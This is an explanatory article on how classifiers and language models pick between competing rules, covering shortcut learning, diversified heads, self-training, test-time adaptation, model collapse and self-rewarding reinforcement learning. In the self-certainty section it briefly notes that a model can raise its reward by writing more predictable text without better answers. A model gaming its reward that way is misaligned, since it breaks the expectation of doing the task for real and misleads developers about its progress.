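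A tiny model shows why training doesn't choose between the rules. Let s be 1 if a comment contains a swear word and 0 if not, and let a be 1 if it attacks somebody and 0 if not. The model computes

score = w₁ × s + w₂ × a − 2,

where a score of 2 gives "abusive" a probability of 0.88 and a score of −2 gives it 0.12. In the old comments, s and a are always equal, so the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose training brings that sum to 4. These are three of the possible results, with the probability of "abusive" for each kind of comment:

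| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Old abusive | Old harmless | Polite insult | Friendly swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| (2, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 4) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A real network is likely to end up near the top row, because a swear word is much easier to detect than an attack. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) calls this preference for easy features simplicity bias. Its examples include a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and one that detected pneumonia from markers that differed between hospitals.

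### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) is the best-known study of the problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images.

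The researchers also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings. Pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 51% of these photographs, compared with 24% of ordinary images from the same classes. Part of that increase comes from error, since the networks classified only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly and two networks can give different wrong answers. The spread in accuracy on pixelated images is better evidence that the networks had learned different rules.

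D'Amour and colleagues argue that if the training data forced a network to learn the wrong rule, every copy would fail in the same way. Variation between copies shows that the data allowed more than one rule and that chance determined which one each copy learned. Language models have the same problem. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took ten versions of a small language model that differed only in their random seed and taught them the same facts about invented people, cities and countries. On questions that required combining two of the facts, the models' accuracy ranged from 30% to 54%.

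However, copies can agree without having learned the right rule, as Young's eight networks illustrated. Sampling several answers from one model can fail in the same way. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. On 50% to 73% of the tasks in one collection, depending on the model, all ten sampled programs behaved identically, so the output gave no sign that the description could be read in more than one way.

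### Training several heads to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed making the network produce the competing rules itself, so that a person can choose between them. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several heads, which are small output layers that each give their own answer. For the website, it would work like this:

1. Train every head on the labelled old comments with the usual cross-entropy loss.
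2. At the same time, run the unlabelled new comments through the network and penalise any statistical dependence between the heads' answers.
3. Rank the new comments by how far apart the heads' probabilities are.
4. Have moderators label the few comments at the top of the list.
5. Keep the head that agrees with the most labels.

The penalty in step 2 is the mutual information between two heads' answers, the number of bits that one answer reveals about the other. It might seem simpler to reward disagreement directly, but a head that always contradicts the first one on new comments still relies on the same feature. Suppose that each of two heads calls half of the new comments abusive:

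| Answers on new comments | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 bit |
| Always opposite | 1 bit |
| The same on half of the comments | 0 bits |

The penalty is lowest in the bottom row, where one head could be classifying comments by swear words and the other by attacks. A head could also avoid the penalty by labeling every new comment abusive, since a constant answer gives no information about the other head's answers. An optional third term in the loss prevents this by keeping the share of comments each head labels abusive near an expected value.

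To test the method, Lee and colleagues removed every exception from three standard datasets, so that a shortcut predicted the training labels perfectly. In Waterbirds, the training images showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. In MultiNLI, a text dataset, the task is to classify how two sentences are related, and words such as "no" and "never" predicted contradictions, much as swear words predict abuse on the website. The table shows worst-group accuracy with two heads and 16 labels.

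| Task | Shortcut | Guessing | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 50.0% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |
| CelebA (open or closed mouth) | Lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 85.6% |

Ordinary training had neither the unlabelled examples nor the 16 labels, so these gaps make DivDis look better than it is. A fairer comparison gives the other methods extra labels too. DivDis with 4 labels still did better than two other methods that used 128 labels for further training.

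Gains were smaller on a shortcut that arose naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a network can learn to detect drains. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the chance that a diseased image scored higher than a healthy one from 71.7% to 73.7%. DivDis can also do worse than other methods when the training data contains some exceptions to the shortcut. On the original CelebA photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a method that gives extra weight to training examples an earlier network got wrong. That method needed group labels to reach 81.1% and fell to 40.6% without them.

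### How many labels it takes to pick a rule

With two rules, a single correct label on a disputed comment is enough. With more rules, the number of labels can grow very slowly. Suppose that eight rules all fit the old comments and that the moderators label three new ones:

| New comment | Rules that call it abusive |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Third | 1, 3, 5, 7 |

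If the moderators call the first comment abusive, rules 1 to 4 remain. If they then call the second harmless, rules 3 and 4 remain, and if they call the third abusive, only rule 3 remains. Each label halves the list, so k rules need about log₂ k labels, or 10 for 1,000 rules. No method can guarantee fewer, because m labels with two possible values can form only 2ᵐ patterns, and each rule needs its own pattern.

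This ideal case assumes that the moderators make no mistakes, that the right rule is on the list, and that some comment always divides the remaining rules in half. If every comment instead separates one rule from all the others, finding the right rule among eight can take seven labels.

Choosing the right comments to label matters more than the number of rules. If 1% of the new comments are disputed, the moderators would have to label about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of including at least one disputed comment. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes an active-learning algorithm from 1994, before DivDis, that avoids this problem by requesting labels only for inputs on which the surviving rules disagree.

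Lee and colleagues give a formula for how many random labels guarantee the choice of the best head. For N heads, a permitted chance of failure δ and a gap Δ between the error rates of the two best heads, it is

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ².

With two heads, a 5% chance of failure and a gap of 50 points, the formula gives about 35 labels. With the website's gap of 1 point, it gives about 88,000, far more than the 10,000 comments in the pool. The formula overstates what the website would need in practice, but it shows how quickly random labelling becomes useless when the rules rarely disagree.

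### When the rules rarely disagree

Rare disagreement also causes trouble earlier, while the heads are being trained. The swear-word rule and the attack rule give the same answer on 99% of the new comments, so their answers are strongly dependent, and the DivDis penalty pushes the heads away from the pair of rules the website needs. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains its models to disagree as much as possible, which suits the website even less. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the choice of unlabelled examples.

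Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this with ACE, the method they describe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. ACE finds the unlabelled examples on which two heads already differ most. It then trains one head towards "abusive" and the other towards "not abusive" on those examples only, and leaves the heads free to agree on the rest. The developer sets a minimum share of examples on which the heads should disagree, and the required share rises from zero to that minimum during training.

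On six datasets, Daniels and colleagues varied the share of examples on which the rules disagreed from 10% to 100%. DivDis did best at 50%, and the method from *Agree to Disagree* did best at 100%. With its minimum set at 10%, ACE beat the others when the share was 10% but got worse as the share rose. With the minimum set at 50%, it did best from 50% upwards and poorly below that. A developer therefore still has to guess how often the rules disagree, although Daniels and colleagues also propose a way to estimate this without labels. Two of the researchers work at AlignedAI, and their paper lists the method as patent pending, so an independent test would be valuable.

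The website's 1% is far below any percentage in that experiment. The site should probably enrich the unlabelled set first, for example with comments that recipients reported but that contain no swear words.

Someone still has to choose a head, and a good choice can raise accuracy considerably. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) compared the methods on the original Waterbirds images, with four heads or models each. The best DivDis head had a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 78.3% for all four together. The paper's own method, which needs no separate unlabelled set, reached 83.5% for the best one and 80.6% for all four. The best-head figures assume a perfect choice, so they are an upper limit.

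In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead aim to make equally accurate models agree. One of their three techniques uses a validation set (labelled data kept out of training) to find and correct a model's bias on a small group of similar cases. This makes decisions more consistent, but the validation set has to include the disputed kinds of comment. Otherwise nothing shows which model is biased, and removing the disagreement would remove the website's only warning.

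### Telling the network which features should not count

A moderator who labels "You're a damn idiot" abusive doesn't tell the network whether the reason is "damn" or "idiot". He could supply that as well. In Right for the Right Reasons, a method that Ross and colleagues published in 2017, a person marks the parts of an input that should not affect the answer. Training then uses attributions, which are estimates of how much each part contributed to the network's answer:

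loss = cross-entropy + λ × (size of the attributions on marked parts).

The number λ sets how much the second term counts. In the tiny model above, marking the swear words adds a penalty that grows with w₁. The old labels fix only the sum of the weights, so training can remove the penalty by moving all the weight to w₂, and the model will still fit those labels equally well. This turns the top row of the table into the bottom row without any new comments.

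The penalty stops the network from relying on one feature but doesn't ensure that it learns the right one. If the abusive comments in the old batch also had more exclamation marks, the network could rely on those instead.

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting shortcuts in image networks when exceptions to the shortcut were very scarce. Methods that used explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than those that didn't. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop. It adds altered copies of training images so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The website could do something similar by adding "You're an idiot" to the training data with the label "abusive". The comparison didn't include Right for the Right Reasons, only a related method that penalises sensitivity to a whole concept. Most of the methods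 needed somebody to mark which training images contained the shortcut, which is often too much work.

People can give richer reasons than a list of forbidden words allows. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues suggest letting a doctor give each symptom a weight, such as 0.8 for a high white blood cell count and 0.4 for fever. They also describe systems that challenge a person whose new label seems to contradict an earlier one, and suggest the person could then explain the difference. Their paper sets out ideas and reports no test results.

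Detailed feedback takes more time to give, and a user study offers some evidence on whether it produces better models. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues had people check a model's descriptions of short videos. Participants either answered yes or no, marked the incorrect words, replaced them, or rewrote the description freely. Training on free text or word-by-word corrections produced the most accurate models, but yes-or-no answers also worked well and took much less time. Participants corrected the model's descriptions, not its reasons for them, so the study is only indirect evidence about feedback on reasons.

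### Correcting an intermediate concept

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes some of the reasons part of the computation. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have named, and a second part computes the class from those concepts alone. For the website, the concepts might be "aimed at a person" (t) and "hostile" (h), each between 0 and 1, with

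score = 3t + 3h − 4.

Suppose the model gives the remark about children t = 0.9 and h = 0.1. The score is −1, so the probability of "abusive" is 0.27. A moderator sees that the model has missed the hostility and changes h to 1, which raises the score to 1.7 and the probability to 0.85. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections significantly improved accuracy on bird photographs and knee X-rays.

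Correcting a concept fixes one decision but does not change the weights. To improve later answers, the developer has to train the network on the correction as a label for that concept. If correct concepts still lead to a wrong class, the fault is in the second part of the network, which predicts the class from the concepts. The developer can read that part's weights directly, and would easily spot a large weight on "contains a swear word."

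The design needs labels for every concept as well as for the class, and the concepts themselves can be unreliable. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a model that had to find its own concepts in dashboard-camera images. Background features dominated, and the model ignored red lights. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) examines another problem, leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. For example, the model might give hostile comments 0.93 if they contain a swear word and 0.91 if they don't, and the second part of the model could learn to use the difference. A moderator who reads both scores as "hostile" would not notice this.

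### If none of the heads has the right rule

Choosing between heads works only if one of them has learned the right rule. Lee and colleagues tested this with collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the training label equally well. They trained a network with four heads. When the handwritten digits alone determined the answer, the best head reached 99.4% accuracy. When the photographs of objects did, which was the hardest case, the best head reached 53.4%, barely better than guessing, although a network trained directly on that task reached 68.7%. If the photographs had been the intended feature, there would have been no good head to choose, however many labels were available.

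The selection step always picks one of the heads, so the website should also check how accurate that head is. If moderators label 20 disputed comments and the two heads match 11 and 9 of those labels, neither has learned the attack rule.

A high score on a few labelled comments doesn't prove which rule the network has learned. Many insults contain the word "you", such as "People like you should never have children", so a head that had learned "abusive comments contain 'you'" would also score well. The labelled comments should therefore include friendly ones with "you" and insults without it.

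### When an explanation doesn't match the computation

A person can also use explanations to choose between heads. In one test, Lee and colleagues joined a picture of a digit to a photograph of a car or truck and made heatmaps of the areas each head relied on. One head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could pick the right head from a single training image, with no new labels.

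Reviewing an explanation of the network's rule helps only if the explanation is accurate. A common way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal numbers. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely occur together with the concept. A probe for "hostile" might detect swear words instead, and a moderator who trusted it would then approve a network that still had the wrong rule.

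Some models select a few words from a text and classify it from those words alone, so the selected words serve as an explanation. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) shows that the selection can create a false pattern even in clean data. For example, if the selecting part picks a comma whenever a comment is abusive and a full stop whenever it isn't, the classifying part can be right every time, even though commas are no more common in abusive comments than in others.

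A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. *UNMASK* (2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter, each with short code to detect it. Another language model then edits texts so that the system can test whether the pattern affects the classifier's answer. If the website's network labels "You're a damn idiot" abusive and "You're an idiot" harmless, it relies on the swear word, even if a heatmap highlights other words. The test can find only patterns that a person or the language model has proposed. An edit can also change the correct answer, so a moderator should label both versions.

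## What happens when a classifier is trained on its own labels

Every method so far needs a person to supply at least a few labels. The website's network could label all 10,000 comments itself in seconds, and a developer could then train it on those labels. A label that a model produces and then learns from is called a pseudo-label, and training on pseudo-labels is called self-training.

### What a pseudo-label does to the scores

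A pseudo-label strengthens whatever answer the network already gave, whether it was right or wrong. For "a total grelk", the gradient is (−0.45, 0.45), and if steps of size 1 act directly on the scores, the network's confidence in "not abusive" rises from 0.55 to 0.75, 0.83 and then 0.87. It rises even though nobody has supplied any information about the word, and a moderator would have called the comment abusive.

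If a developer uses the network's whole output p as a soft target, the label y equals p, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. Similarly, *Self-Training*, a 2022 survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, notes that if a developer pseudo-labels every example at once and retrains, the new classifier performs exactly like the old one. Useful methods therefore make the target differ from the prediction, for example by training on only some of the pseudo-labels, or by computing the label from an earlier version of the network or a different version of the input.

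Entropy minimisation has the same effect without explicit labels. The developer adds the entropy of the network's outputs to the loss, so training pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. With two classes and natural logarithms, the gradient on the first score is

−p₁ × p₂ × (s₁ − s₂),

and the gradient on the second is the same number with the opposite sign. For the slang comment this gives −0.55 × 0.45 × 0.2 = −0.05, so the gradient is (−0.05, 0.05). It points the same way as the pseudo-label's gradient but is nine times weaker. It is zero at an even split and strongest at a confidence of about 0.82, so entropy minimisation mainly affects comments on which the network already leans one way.

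Neither method can correct a confident error. For "People like you should never have children", the pseudo-label produces a gradient of (−0.02, 0.02), which slightly reinforces the error, whereas a moderator's label would push the classifier strongly toward the correct answer.

### From Scudder's machine to pseudo-labelling

Training a classifier on its own labels is an older idea than modern neural networks. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analysed a machine that had to detect an unknown, fixed pattern that appeared at random. With a teacher, the machine converged to the best possible detector. When Scudder replaced the teacher with the machine's own output, the "untaught" machine never reached the best detector, but he found that it would perform almost as well in any practical case.

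That result depended on knowing a lot about the problem in advance. In *Learning to recognize patterns without a teacher*, Fralick (1967) studied patterns whose statistical description was known except for a limited set of numbers, which a machine could estimate from repeated experience, but a developer has no such description of abusive comments.

Amini and colleagues describe the modern procedure, which for the website would look like this:

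1. Train the network on the comments that moderators have labelled.
2. Run it on the unlabelled comments.
3. Turn its most confident answers into pseudo-labels.
4. Retrain the network on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no confident answers remain to add.

Step 3 rests on the assumption that a classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between classes, where its confidence is low. A low threshold lets in many wrong labels. A very high one relies too heavily on a confidence estimate that may be biased, because it comes from a small labelled sample. With a threshold of 0.95, the website's network would leave out the chess and slang comments but add the remark about children to the training set as harmless.

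### Confirmation bias

A wrong pseudo-label does most of its harm in later rounds of training, because the network fits the error, becomes more confident in it and produces the same wrong label again. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this confirmation bias and defines it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels.

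The researchers measured it on CIFAR-10 by keeping the human labels for 500 or 4,000 images and having the network label the rest. Each training batch has 100 images, and with only 500 human labels, about one of them is human-labelled, so they tried guaranteeing at least 16 per batch. They also tried mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The table shows the error on images kept out of training.

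| Method | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Networks trained on the human labels alone had test errors of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. The comparison is rough because those networks also trained on images with altered colours, but it suggests that plain pseudo-labels helped when there were 4,000 human labels and hurt when there were 500. The network's certainty about its wrong answers also rose sharply during training, and both safeguards slowed the rise.

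The safeguards don't always work. With 500 labels and a different network design, the error was 29.5% with both safeguards in place, until further measures reduced it to 10.9%. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse as human labels become scarcer, and traced much of the problem to the start of training, when accurate pseudo-labels matter most.

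Early in training, a network can lower its loss by giving every image the same class. To prevent this, Arazo and colleagues also added a penalty that grows as the network's average output moves away from the expected class proportions. They assumed that all ten classes were equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10. If the website assumed its two classes were equally common when only one comment in ten is abusive, the penalty would push the network to flag many harmless comments.

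### When self-training works

A network trained on its own labels can learn a lot from a few human labels if the training is well designed. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) makes two versions of each unlabelled image, one slightly altered, for example by flipping it or moving it a few pixels, and the other heavily distorted. If the network's confidence on the first version is at least 0.95, its answer becomes the pseudo-label for the second. Because the target and the prediction now come from different inputs, the gradient carries some information, namely that the distortion should not change the class.

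With 250 human labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with about 50% for ordinary pseudo-labelling in the same comparison. With 40 labels, four per class, FixMatch still reached 88.6%. The distortion was essential to these results, since accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to guessing, when the researchers altered both versions of each image only slightly.

Sohn and colleagues also tried training with a single labelled image per class. With ten images chosen at random, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, depending mostly on which images were chosen. They then chose images by how typical each was of its class. The most typical set gave a median accuracy of 78%, and a set of outliers gave 10%, the same as guessing. The gap shows how much accuracy depends on the starting examples, though a developer couldn't copy this selection because the ranking came from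 models trained on all the labels.

#### A good start and a bad start

Suppose that an embedding places ten comments on a line, with five harmless ones at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and five abusive ones at 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The classifier computes the average position of each class and gives a new comment the class whose average is closer. In each round, it pseudo-labels all the unlabelled comments and recomputes the averages.

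Suppose that moderators have labelled the harmless comment at 0 and the abusive one at 7. The halfway point is 3.5, so the classifier wrongly labels the comment at 4 abusive. The averages then become 1.5 for harmless and 8.2 for abusive, which moves the halfway point to 4.8 and puts the comment at 4 on the correct side. The next round moves the halfway point to 5.5, in the middle of the gap, where it stays.

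Now suppose the groups are in the same places, but the comment at 3 is really a polite insult and the one at 8 is friendly swearing. Moderators happen to label only these two, both correctly. The average for "abusive" is 3 and the average for "harmless" is 8, so the classifier calls everything below 5.5 abusive and everything above it harmless. It gets the other eight comments wrong. In the next round the averages are 2 and 9, but the halfway point is still 5.5, so the labels stay the same however long training continues.

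The classifier has separated the two groups perfectly but swapped their names. Labeling one more typical comment per class is enough to fix this. If moderators also label the comment at 1 harmless and the one at 9 abusive, the averages start at 4.5 for harmless and 6 for abusive, and all eight typical comments end up with the right label. The classifier would still mislabel the two unusual comments without their human labels.

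#### The expansion condition

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proved that self-training can correct its own errors under two conditions. Two inputs are neighbours if small alterations can make them identical.

- **Expansion:** if you take any small set of examples from one class, its neighbourhood within that class is several times larger than the set.
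- **Separation:** few examples have neighbours in another class.

If these conditions hold and the classifier gives neighbouring inputs the same answer, every patch of wrong pseudo-labels borders a larger area of correct ones. To match the wrong labels, the classifier would have to misclassify many correctly labelled inputs next to them, so it fits the data better by not matching the few wrong labels.

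The theorem requires the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of every class, and neighbourhoods to be more than three times as large as the sets they surround. The final error is then at most

2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

Here μ measures how often a small alteration crosses into another class, and c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the worst class's error rate. If the pseudo-labels are wrong on 10% of each class, the expansion factor is 6, and μ is 1%, the bound is 0.4 × 10% + 2.4 × 1% = 6.4%. In the example, the good start was within the limit, with one of five harmless comments wrong, and the bad start was far outside it.

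The theorem describes the best classifier for a particular training objective, and ordinary training may not find it. Wei and colleagues also show that, without any human labels, a method of this kind can recover the classes but not their names, as in the bad start.

Most of the evidence that real data meets the conditions comes from images. For text, the polite insults are a likely exception. If they are close to one another and to harmless comments but far from other insults, they have no correctly labelled insults as neighbours, so expansion fails for this group and its wrong labels remain. The theorem also assumes that every example has exactly one true class, but the chess comment does not. Self-training would push the network towards certainty on that comment, erasing the division that human soft labels preserve.

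### Classifiers that keep adapting while in use

Some systems continue self-training after deployment. This is called test-time adaptation, and it is useful when the inputs change, for example when a camera lens gets dirty or users adopt new slang.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a network by minimising the entropy of its outputs on each incoming batch. It changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal numbers and contain less than 1% of its weights. On ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, Tent had a 44.0% error rate, against 49.9% for a method that only recalculated the normalisation statistics for the new images.

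Recalculating the statistics accounts for much of the benefit. On badly damaged CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the network's error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and entropy minimisation then lowered it slightly, to 14.3%. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, because the network was wrong so often at the start that becoming more confident did harm.

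#### How adaptation collapses to one class

The entropy of a network's predictions is lowest when it gives every input the same class with complete certainty. Wang and colleagues recognised that optimising a single prediction has this trivial solution, and tried to prevent it by adapting shared weights over whole batches. These updates can still push the network towards giving every input the same class when one class is more common than the others.

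Suppose that a batch contains nine harmless comments, each with a probability of 0.88 for "not abusive", and one abusive comment with a probability of 0.12. All ten answers are right. The simplest shared change is to add the same amount to the "not abusive" score of every comment:

| Amount added | "Not abusive", harmless comments | "Not abusive", abusive comment | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
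| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.22 bits |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.08 bits |

Entropy falls with each row of the table, while the network loses its ability to detect abuse. Accuracy drops only from 100% to 90%, so a moderator who saw only the overall accuracy might miss this loss.

#### What happens in long runs

Early tests of these methods were short. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark in which the type and severity of image damage keep changing, to measure accuracy after long adaptation. All but one of the leading methods eventually collapsed and did worse than a network that never adapted. The methods that collapsed included some designed to resist it.

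The researchers then tried resetting the network to its original weights at regular intervals. This matched or beat the earlier methods on every benchmark they considered. The original weights came from training on human labels, so each reset discards any errors the network has since learned from its own labels.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy falls sharply immediately after each reset, and notes that no single reset interval is likely to suit every case. It also reports the long-run problem with other kinds of change, such as a move from photographs to drawings and other renditions. Some of the affected methods take their pseudo-labels from a "mean teacher", a slowly changing average of the network's past weights, which should in theory have prevented the problem.

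A system can also reset only when something seems to be going wrong. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) monitors the entropy and distribution of the network's outputs and resets the network when they drift too far. In nine runs of a million images each, this raised accuracy by two to three percentage points over resets at fixed intervals.

Other safeguards limit what the network learns from. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which adapts only on low-entropy inputs, and SAR, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the entropy. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that adapting on high-entropy inputs can reduce accuracy, which is a reason to filter them out. But the filter would still admit the remark about children, because its entropy is only 0.14 bits.

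All these signals come from the network itself. A drift detector can detect that the outputs have changed, but it doesn't measure whether they have become more accurate, and it would miss an error that was there from the start. The website would do better to keep a few hundred human-labeled comments out of training, including enough abusive ones, and regularly test the adapted network on them. If the adapted network detects less abuse than the original did, the developer should restore the original weights.

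### Model collapse

So far, the inputs have been real and only the labels have come from the model. A developer with too few abusive comments to train on might also ask a language model to write some. If later models train on this output and then write training examples for their successors, the data can lose its rare cases, a problem known as model collapse.

Sampling alone can make rare cases disappear from the training data. Suppose that one comment in 1,000 contains an insult aimed at a small religious group, and that each model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly. The first model writes 1,000 comments, the second trains only on those and writes another 1,000, and so on. The first batch has a 37% chance of containing no such insult, and once a batch contains none, no later model can learn it. The chance that the insult has disappeared is 73% by the fifth batch and 84%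 by the tenth. Real models also make errors, which add to the loss.

In a 2024 paper in Nature, Shumailov and colleagues showed this effect in language models by repeatedly fine-tuning a small model on text that the previous generation had produced. Later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some passages that it would almost never have produced. The researchers distinguish an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

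Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers rarely throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to everything collected before. In a simple linear model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the error in generation n is proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

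which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast. In the example above, keeping the 1,000 original comments would guarantee that the rare insult stays in the training data, although its share would shrink as generated comments accumulated.

Accumulation also requires more computation in every generation. Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of all the data collected so far. The error was higher than with full accumulation but seemed to level off instead of growing without limit.

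Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a theoretical analysis. If a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and of lower quality, more data can eventually stop improving the model, even when that share is small. This doesn't contradict the result on accumulation, because an error that stays below a limit may still be larger than that of a model trained only on human data. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the dispute comes from such differences in what "model collapse" means, and counted eight definitions in the literature.

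Checking generated examples before training on them can also help. Feng and colleagues found that selecting synthetic data with outside feedback, even imperfect feedback, could prevent the loss in performance. For the website, moderators could reject generated comments with the wrong label. They would also have to add real comments containing the kinds of abuse that the model no longer generates, because rejecting bad examples doesn't replace missing ones.

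## What happens when a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

A language model solves a maths problem by writing out its reasoning word by word and ending with a final answer, such as 12, rather than by choosing from a fixed list of classes. Each step involves some randomness, so the model may reach several different answers if it attempts the same problem eight times. Developers improve such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions, each solution receives a reward, and training makes solutions with high rewards more likely.

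The reward usually comes from an external reference. In maths, for example, a program scores a solution 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that many tasks have no exact answer to check against, and that a model writes more solutions during training than people can check. Some developers therefore compute the reward from the model's own answers, much as a classifier can supply its own pseudo-labels.

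### Majority-vote reward step by step

Zuo and colleagues introduced one version of this in 2025 under the name TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a very similar method. Both follow these steps:

1. Pick a batch of problems and have the model write several solutions to each.
2. Take the most frequent final answer to each problem as its pseudo-label.
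3. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that ends with this answer and 0 to the others.
4. Subtract the average reward for the problem from each reward. The result is the solution's advantage.
5. Change the weights so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Then return to step 1.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem. Five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, so the pseudo-label is 12 and the average reward is 0.625. The table compares the advantages under this pseudo-label with those under a gold label of 15.

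| Final answer | Solutions | Advantage, majority vote | Advantage, gold label 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

On this problem, rewarding the majority answer makes the correct answer less likely. If 12 had been correct, the two columns would have been identical. If all eight solutions had agreed, every advantage would have been zero, and the problem would not have affected the update.

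GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. The standard deviation here is 0.48, so an advantage of +0.375 becomes +0.77.

### Self-certainty

A second kind of reward, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the model's confidence in each word it writes. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each of the V words in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread, averaged over the whole solution. For one position it is

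self-certainty = −ln V − (1/V) × Σ ln pᵢ.

With a vocabulary of four words, equal probabilities score 0, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 0.43, and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 2.08. The highest-scoring solutions to each problem get positive advantages.

Rewarding a language model for confidence in its own output is close to entropy minimisation in classifiers. It needs no vote and no final answer that a program can extract, so it also works for essays. But the model can raise its reward by writing more predictable text, whether or not its answers improve.

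### Gains without labels

Majority-vote training can improve a model considerably. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the majority accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training in mathematics, from 66.4% to 85.2% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Majority accuracy is the share of problems on which the most frequent of 64 answers is correct. After training, a single answer was right more often than the majority answer had been before. TTRL trains on the test problems themselves, without their gold labels, so these figures don't measure how well the model would do on new problems.

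Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on three collections of maths problems, with 32 solutions per problem, and measured its accuracy on three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with each collection. With two of the collections, it essentially matched the best result from training on gold labels.

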